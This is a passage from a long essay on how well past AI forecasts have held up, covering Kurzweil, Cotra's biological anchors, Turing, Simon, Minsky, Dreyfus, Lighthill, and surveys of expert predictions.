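The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) found that an Apple iMac Pro costing more than $10,000 did 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 1,800 times less than Kurzweil had predicted for a $6,000 machine in 2019. Chips designed for AI came closer. The V100 cost about $10,000 and did 10^14 FLOP/s, so $6,000 bought about 300 times less computing power than he had predicted. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49 per cent a year, that gap will close in about 2034.

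Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, using scans detailed enough to show how each region works. Neuroscientists are still far from that, and today's language models learned from text instead. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have been right about the date but wrong about the price of the hardware and the source of the software.

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contained many shorter-term predictions. He later counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct or, in another tally, 127 of 147. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people answered his own appeal, and others took part through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about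 2019 and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Kurzweil | 86% or 94% | – | – |
| For 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

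These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows what score a well-informed guesser would have got. Some statements were also much easier to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. An assessor who marked the first false and the second true gave him one hit out of two, although only the first was a bold prediction. The statements also overlap. Several misses for 2019 came from the same expectation that virtual reality would be convincing and widespread.

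Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called Kurzweil's record surprisingly good but his self-assessment very inaccurate, which they thought cast some doubt on his later predictions. A commenter on Armstrong's first post noticed that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware. Live captions and translation apps had appeared by 2019, but carbon nanotube chips had not. These programs arrived roughly on time even though computers were much less powerful than Kurzweil had expected, so they evidently didn't need the hardware he had in mind.

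Kurzweil has a public bet on his main forecast. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem. A language model passed a Turing test with five-minute conversations in 2025, but that test didn't meet these terms, and the bet is still open.

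### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the third premise with a quantity she could try to estimate. Developers now create most of an AI's software by training it, so she asked how much compute they would need to train "transformative" AI with the algorithms of 2020. By "transformative" she meant that it would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew the answer, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

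| Anchor | What it counts | Rough size (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the brain's activity up to adulthood | 10^24 (raw count) | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | training with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | training with feedback after hours or days | 10^35 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | training with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
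| Genome | training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | the activity of all nervous systems among our ancestors and their contemporaries | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10 per cent went to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

For the three brain-sized networks, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

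She took the first from estimates of the brain's speed and the third from how many more examples existing networks need as they grow. The seconds per example are the "horizon", the time a network has to act before it learns whether it did well. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. A horizon 1,000 times as long requires 1,000 times as much compute, which is why the three sizes are spaced a factor of 1,000 apart.

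*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that the evolution anchor covers every animal since the first ones with neurons. Tiny worms called nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. All these nervous systems together perform roughly 10^25 FLOP/s, and a billion years is a little over 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 10^41 FLOP. Scott Alexander gives 10^45 in his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). At its peak speed, Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years to perform even 10^41 FLOP.

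The middle of the weighted range is about 10^35 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23, so developers had twelve orders of magnitude to go. Alexander reports that Cotra's inputs imply 3.6-fold growth in effective compute each year. At a constant rate, the wait would be

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years

which leads to about 2042. Cotra's median was later, around 2050, because she assumed that growth in spending would slow once a single training run cost about 1 per cent of a large country's output. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. A year later Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

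### Which inputs proved wrong

By 2025 forecasters could check several of these inputs. John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with estimates from Epoch AI, and Alexander used the comparison to judge Cotra's report as well. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, although they had not allowed for training runs getting longer. Their large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Epoch estimated a gain of 200 per cent, a tripling each year.

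Repeating the simple calculation shows how much this mattered.

| Inputs | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| The same, with threefold algorithmic gains | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI for everything | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms accounts for nine of the ten years. Crox also put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, which then gave 2030.

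Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That is a 1.7-fold gain each year, but Cotra lowered it to 1.3-fold because she suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Using the study's own rate would have moved the date in the simple calculation only to 2038. The rest of the error arose because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while methods for the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

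The corrected date is also uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year for algorithmic progress. Combined with Epoch's 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, that range gives dates from 2029 to 2035. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

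Alexander says Cotra's forecast is about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, since human-level AI doesn't exist yet. We can now check her growth rates, but not yet her estimate of the compute required. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is far above the raw lifetime anchor but a thousandth of the smallest brain-sized network anchor, so the shortcomings of such models are evidence against only the lifetime anchor.

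### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the compute required for human-level AI depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. Designers who understood it very well might need less compute than a brain uses, while those who understood nothing might have to repeat evolution. The brain's speed is the same in either case, so forecasters can't use it to predict when researchers will find software that works at a given scale.

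Yudkowsky cited Moravec's forecast as an earlier failure, saying Moravec had expected human-level AI by 2010. This is unfair, because Moravec's 2010 date was for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer. But a supercomputer that powerful existed by 2004 and did not bring human-level AI, which supports Yudkowsky's main point.

David Schneider-Joseph later pointed out a similar weakness in Cotra's report, and Alexander passed on his observation in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 300 times worse than the brain's, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparing other natural and artificial devices, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Most of these comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improved enormously between 2000 and 2020.

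One reply is that a rough figure is enough for the model. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors nearly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. This shows that the date doesn't depend much on the weights, but the middle anchor could still be wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to put limits on the date. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, so developers with as much compute as evolution used should be able to do the same, even without understanding intelligence. *Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* doubts that this sets a limit. It argues that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search, so developers could use 10^41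 FLOP without finding one.

Events since 2021 have supported Cotra on one point and Yudkowsky on another. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, but Alexander finds that none has appeared. Reasoning models changed the trend in time horizons, but Alexander does not consider them a large enough break to count as one. Progress has come largely from more compute and better use of it, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because researchers would probably find better methods first if existing ones were going to take that long. Most forecasts have since moved towards earlier dates.

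*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. It says that estimating the required compute is the hard part, and that Cotra got that estimate seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, praised her framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates.

Cotra's framework can still be used after that replacement because her growth rates affect the date at least as much as her anchors do. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it will pass the short-horizon anchor of 10^32 in about 2029 and the evolution anchor in about 2037. At 3.6-fold a year, it will pass them in about 2036 and 2052. The dates from the faster rate require spending, chips and algorithms to keep improving at recent rates for more than a decade, and companies may run short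 of money or electricity long before then.

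## Predictions from Turing to the 1990s and what became of them

Most people who forecast AI in the 1950s and 1960s relied on a handful of working programs and their own sense of which problems were hard. They had no growth curve to extend. Nearly all of the dates they gave have passed, so we can now check their forecasts if we can settle what the wording meant.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He predicted that "in about fifty years' time" machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent. chance of making the right identification" in a five-minute conversation. Such a machine would fool at least three interrogators in ten,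 compared with the five in ten who would be wrong if they guessed at random.

He also said how much memory the machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the lower end, suspected that most of it held visual impressions, and settled on 10^9 bits for the game, which is 125 megabytes. He expected engineers to provide this and thought computers were probably fast enough already. The problem was "mainly one of programming". He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people could fill the memory in fifty years if they never threw anything away:

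60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9

He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 students and 158 paid participants from the recruitment website Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The researchers told some of the language models to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and knows little about the world. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The table shows how often interrogators picked the real person.

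| AI system | Student interrogators | Prolific interrogators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 72% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 83% | 75% |

When playing the character, both models easily met Turing's 70 per cent limit in both groups. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human far more often than they chose the actual human. Without the character, both models met the limit with Prolific volunteers but narrowly missed it with students.

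The limit is rather low. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games with Prolific interrogators, and two more wins would have taken it past Turing's mark. Some interrogators judged it human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. An interrogator in 2000 would have had no such expectation, so ELIZA might not have done as well then. Most interrogators also asked easy questions. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Yet saying something strange was among the best ways to expose the machine.

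Turing's prediction therefore came true after about seventy-five years instead of fifty. The exact date depends on what counts as the imitation game. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had fooled a third of the judges. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot denies that the chatbot passed. Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a simpler version in which the interrogator talks to only one partner, and GPT-4 passed as human 54 per cent of the time. In three-party games with older language models, interrogators had spotted the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

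The memory estimate explains part of the delay. Ordinary personal computers had about 10^9 bits of working memory by 2000, as Turing expected, but no program that fitted into them could play the game well. The version of Llama 3.1 in the test has 405 billion parameters, which take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. That is 6,500 times Turing's allowance but within his range for the brain. His estimate of the speed required was further off. Llama needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token, and a computer of 1950, at roughly a thousand operations a second, would have taken 25 years to produce one. These figures were sufficient but may not be necessary, since a smaller model might also pass.

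Turing was right that a learning machine would be quicker to build than one programmed by hand, and that the machine would have to hide its strengths in the test, for example by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's test, interrogators who judged a partner human because it seemed to know too little to be an AI were usually right, and the AI that succeeded in passing as human played a character who didn't know much.

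Turing gave a longer estimate in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). When the mathematician Max Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. Proudfoot concludes that Turing never predicted a machine would pass his test by about 2000. The 1952 estimate is compatible with his earlier prediction, since fooling three people in ten for five minutes is much easier than passing a test in which any question is allowed.

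The 1952 forecast fails if a machine succeeds before 2052, and it may already have failed. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask anything, but only for five minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises that design and cites ten games without a time limit, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Ten games with an older model can't show how the best models would do now. The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor would come closer to the test Newman had in mind.

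### The Dartmouth summer

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their goals were machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought ten well-chosen people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals by the end of that summer.

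Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions very wrong, and in 2014 they considered all the tasks still unfinished. But the Dartmouth proposal promised only progress on one or more goals. By that standard it did less badly, because Newell and Simon came to the workshop with a program that proved theorems in logic, though they had done most of the work beforehand. McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was "harder than we thought".

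The organisers had good reasons for their confidence. They had often made progress on complex problems by starting with simple models, and computers were already doing calculations that took skilled people a long time. Understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, didn't look harder than those calculations. AI researchers later learned that the tasks people find easiest, such as seeing and walking, often need the most computation. The small memories of computers were already a warning sign. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, held 73,728 bits, and Turing thought a five-minute conversation would take about 14,000 times as many.

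Armstrong and colleagues still think the proposal would have been the most credible forecast available in 1955. Its backers were the leading experts, they had broken the problem into parts, and nobody had a solid reason to call the tasks infeasible. In their view, its main fault was that it didn't state its uncertainty.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The speech, which he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell, was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) and contained four predictions for the next ten years.

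| Prediction | By November 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | no | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | no | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, though people had posed it; later systems have gone further |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | no general acceptance | depends on the critics |
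| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | no | influential in the study of thinking, but never true of most theories |

None of the four predictions came true on time. The one about chess took nearly forty years instead of ten. In an exchange of emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon nevertheless called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That description is defensible if only the direction of progress counts, but his dates would have badly misled anyone who planned on them.

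In the speech, Simon based his dates on successful examples that he admitted were "still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another proved theorems, and a third played a fair game of checkers. A computer in Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had told him was interesting. He assumed that researchers could extend the same methods to much larger problems in a few years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that people with the most imagination and expertise may be too excited by a field's advances to see its difficulties.

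Simon and Newell also misjudged how a machine would win at chess. They hoped to copy people's rules of thumb, but Deep Blue relied heavily on speed, examining about 200 million positions a second. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, yet Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the date correctly and still have been completely wrong about what would follow.

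### Human-level machines within a generation

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he included it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980, or in 1985 by the later date, and machines could not do all human work in either year.

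Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage lists jobs that people would keep. But Simon's argument there is based on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, so people would still have jobs even if machines could do every one of them better. Simon also repeats in the passage that machines would be technologically capable of any work. The context therefore changes his economic forecast but not his technical one. The economic forecast has been more accurate so far. Simon expected people to keep manual work in rough surroundings, the operation of earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services, and people still do most of this work.

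I. J. Good forecast several times when an artificial brain would arrive. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

Good's best-known forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay that most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this is one of the few early forecasts with a defined event, a deadline and at least a rough probability, and Good deserves some credit for hedging. If he meant 60 per cent, he scores 0.36 on the squared-error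 rule, not much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

Good explained his reasoning in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He estimated that the whole project would cost between $50 million and $5 billion. But no one had yet built a machine with a lizard's intelligence, and he treated every later step as a question of expense.

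In 1961, at the age of 33, Minsky cautiously predicted that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". None had done so when he died in 2016. By 1967 he was more confident, "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened between 1992 and 1997. By then computers could play excellent chess, but they translated poorly and could not hold an ordinary conversation.

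Like Turing, Minsky seems to have underestimated how much computing power AI would need. In 1961 he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but said it was still possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

In November 1970 *Life* magazine attributed a far more extreme prediction to Minsky, quoting him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways. Brad Darrach, who wrote it, called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot he was describing. He claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach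 had never seen the demonstrations he described. The quotation is too unreliable to count as a failed forecast by Minsky.

Minsky's actual view in 1970 is harder to establish. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. McCarthy's earliest version, from 1977, was five to 500 years. That range reflects the uncertainty, but nobody could show that it was too optimistic until 2477.

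### How widespread was the optimism?

Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many predictions. He concluded that optimism was highest from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated it. Most early publications on AI contained nothing about how fast the field would progress. Some predictions sound bolder out of context, and the *Life* quotation is probably false.

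Others at the time were more careful. Writing in 1960 about people and computers working together, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military importance before 1980. He allowed that this partnership might last ten years or 500. In a panel discussion the following year, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false. When Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

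These examples show that the optimists didn't convince everybody, but not how many researchers agreed with them. Researchers who published no date may have expected slow progress, or they may simply have been getting on with their work. The first survey of the field, which Donald Michie published in 1973, found that most respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, but by then disappointment had set in.

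Muehlhauser's finding is also more about how many people held each view than about how much influence they had. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy founded or led the main American AI groups, and a government department that wanted expert advice would naturally have asked them. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have shared their optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists, though he might also have resisted it. He thinks he would probably have sided with the doubters after more than 40 hours of serious study. He acknowledges that he wrote this knowing how the predictions had turned out.

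The early failures are therefore good evidence that leading experts can be wrong by decades, but weaker evidence about experts in general. The men who made these predictions worked closely together and relied on the same few programs, so their mistakes were hardly independent.

### The sceptics' record

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He described a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted correctly that it would continue. He argued that people understand words through context and recognise objects by largely unconscious processes, while programs of the time followed explicit rules. Work in the following decade supported this diagnosis, as researchers found that their methods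 worked on carefully simplified problems but failed on realistic ones.

Dreyfus was less reliable on what computers would never do. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, but whether he was right depends on what "decent" means. Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat him in 1967. He also claimed that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, but language models running on digital computers now handle it routinely.

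Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on this point. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but other passages make clear that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading he was mostly right, since today's models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The looser wording was still a mistake, because a claim that machines will never do something has no deadline after which it counts as correct, and a later machine could still disprove it.

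Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus was right and the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were wrong, although every reasonable test of credibility favoured the organisers. They were the best experts available, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. He was also insulting, which may have put readers off. AI researchers hardly answered him, and when they did, they often misrepresented his arguments.

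James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed AI for his country's research council in 1973. His main objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply with each step. If a chess player has 35 possible moves in each position, there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and nearly 3 × 10^15 sequences of ten. A program that solves a toy problem may therefore fail on a real one. The British government relied on his report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

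Lighthill was right about the programs he examined, and the same difficulty held AI back for years. But he treated it as more lasting than it was. Faster computers and better search methods overcame it in chess, and later programs learned which moves were worth considering. He also expected automation and the study of the brain to separate, and saw little value in research that tried to connect them, but artificial neural networks came from that kind of research.

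Shannon made better forecasts than either of them, although he had helped to organise Dartmouth. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components perform a function together and no single part has an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from imitating nerve cells for "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he was right. He thought first-rate translation would require some grasp of meaning and might take a long time. He also thought machines cleverer than people were far off, if they ever came. He was less accurate about the programs that Simon and Newell favoured, expecting them to produce remarkable advances within ten or twenty years.

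His forecasts were vaguer than Simon's and so harder to refute. But he gave reasons for them, and those reasons concerned specific obstacles that researchers did meet.

### Japan's ten-year plan and Vinge's window

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason, translate and talk with their users. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored much of the money it had withdrawn after Lighthill's report. When the main project ended in 1992, its engineers had built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but these could not converse or translate as planned. Ordinary workstations had also become fast enough to make special hardware much less necessary. The planners had relied on logical rules that people would have to write down, whereas the systems that eventually met such goals learned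 from data.

The commercial excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one kind of problem. Some of them worked. By 1986 a system called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders. Muehlhauser found little sign that the researchers expected human-level AI soon. Several remembered the exaggeration of the 1960s and warned against repeating it. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to describe the collapse they feared.

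A different group of people revived forecasts of superhuman machines. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Like Moravec and Kurzweil, he based much of his case on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

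Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people at everything. Since he predicted only the means to create one, a defender could say that the necessary methods existed by then and needed more computing power. Nobody can check that claim until such a machine exists. His window of 2005 to 2030 is easier to judge. He was right that no such machine would appear before 2005, by which time many earlier forecasts had expired, but the window does not close until 2030.

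## What collections of forecasts and expert surveys show

The famous forecasts came from a few people who liked making them, so we can't infer from them what AI researchers in general expected. To try to find out, researchers have collected all the published predictions they could and asked many experts the same question in surveys.

### Ninety-five predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They expected the predictions to be poor, because experts do best on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI are guessing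 when a single event will happen, and they may wait decades to find out.

Few predictors had named a single year, so Armstrong converted each prediction to one date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer of a survey. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below human level or far above it. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or a deadline.

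How a forecast is converted into a date can change the result. Vinge's "within thirty years" is 30 years ahead if read as a deadline and 15 if read as a range, while the midpoint of his 2005 to 2030 window is 24 years ahead. Some statements give no date. Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", and Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that he never explained how long that was.

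The 95 predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which accounted for 34 of the dates. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a predictor's work seem important but too distant for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the magazine editor Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. If dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, 17 per cent would fall within that five-year range, so the data give the law little support.

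Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and they had put AI about as far in the future as the other predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer forecasts suffered from the same biases. The hint is weak because only fairly short forecasts could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive within fifty years, for example, could not fail until 2020.

### The spreadsheet error

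The paper's most damaging claim was that 62 experts and 33 non-experts had given almost identical waiting times, so expertise seemed to add nothing. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a date. The label "expert authority", which 62 entries had, covered both experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. AI researchers who gave an argument or a model had been counted as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding rested on this mistake.

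Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article, counted as an expert. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) researchers are those who work specifically on machines with broad, human-like abilities.

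| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The correction does not affect the wide disagreement or the result on lifetimes, because neither depended on the misread column. The cluster at about twenty years is still clear among AGI researchers and futurists, but nearly three-quarters of the predictions by other AI researchers fell outside the 10-to-25-year band. The new table does not support the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike. Its groups differ considerably, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

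The table can't show which group is most accurate. AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or people who expect success soon may be more likely to work on AGI.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, taken in 1972 and published by Michie in 1973. The respondents split roughly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers, with a median of 50 years, and says that almost three-quarters of them had not been proved wrong by 2015. Five years before the poll, Minsky had publicly predicted that machines would match most of human intellect within a generation.

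Michie's poll has far more respondents than the rest of the early record, since MIRI's collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Yet Armstrong's rule for surveys had reduced the poll to one entry at fifty years, with the same weight as a single remark by Good. As a result, the collection had no entry from before the 1990s with a forecast of more than fifty years, although about a third of Michie's respondents had given one.

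The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected a 35-year wait had to choose 20 or 50 years. Michie said little about how the participants were selected. The poll also came too late to show what researchers believed in 1960.

Still, the poll is good evidence that the famous quotations overstate how optimistic the field was in the early 1970s. Firschein (1973), which appears to reprint the results, also called machines "still remote" from human thought. But the typical respondent was also too optimistic. The fifty years ended in 2022, so only respondents who chose more than fifty years can still be right.

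### Surveys since 2012

The next known survey of this kind came more than three decades later. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, found that many of the early surveys mostly asked people who were not AI scientists, or people already devoted to human-level AI.

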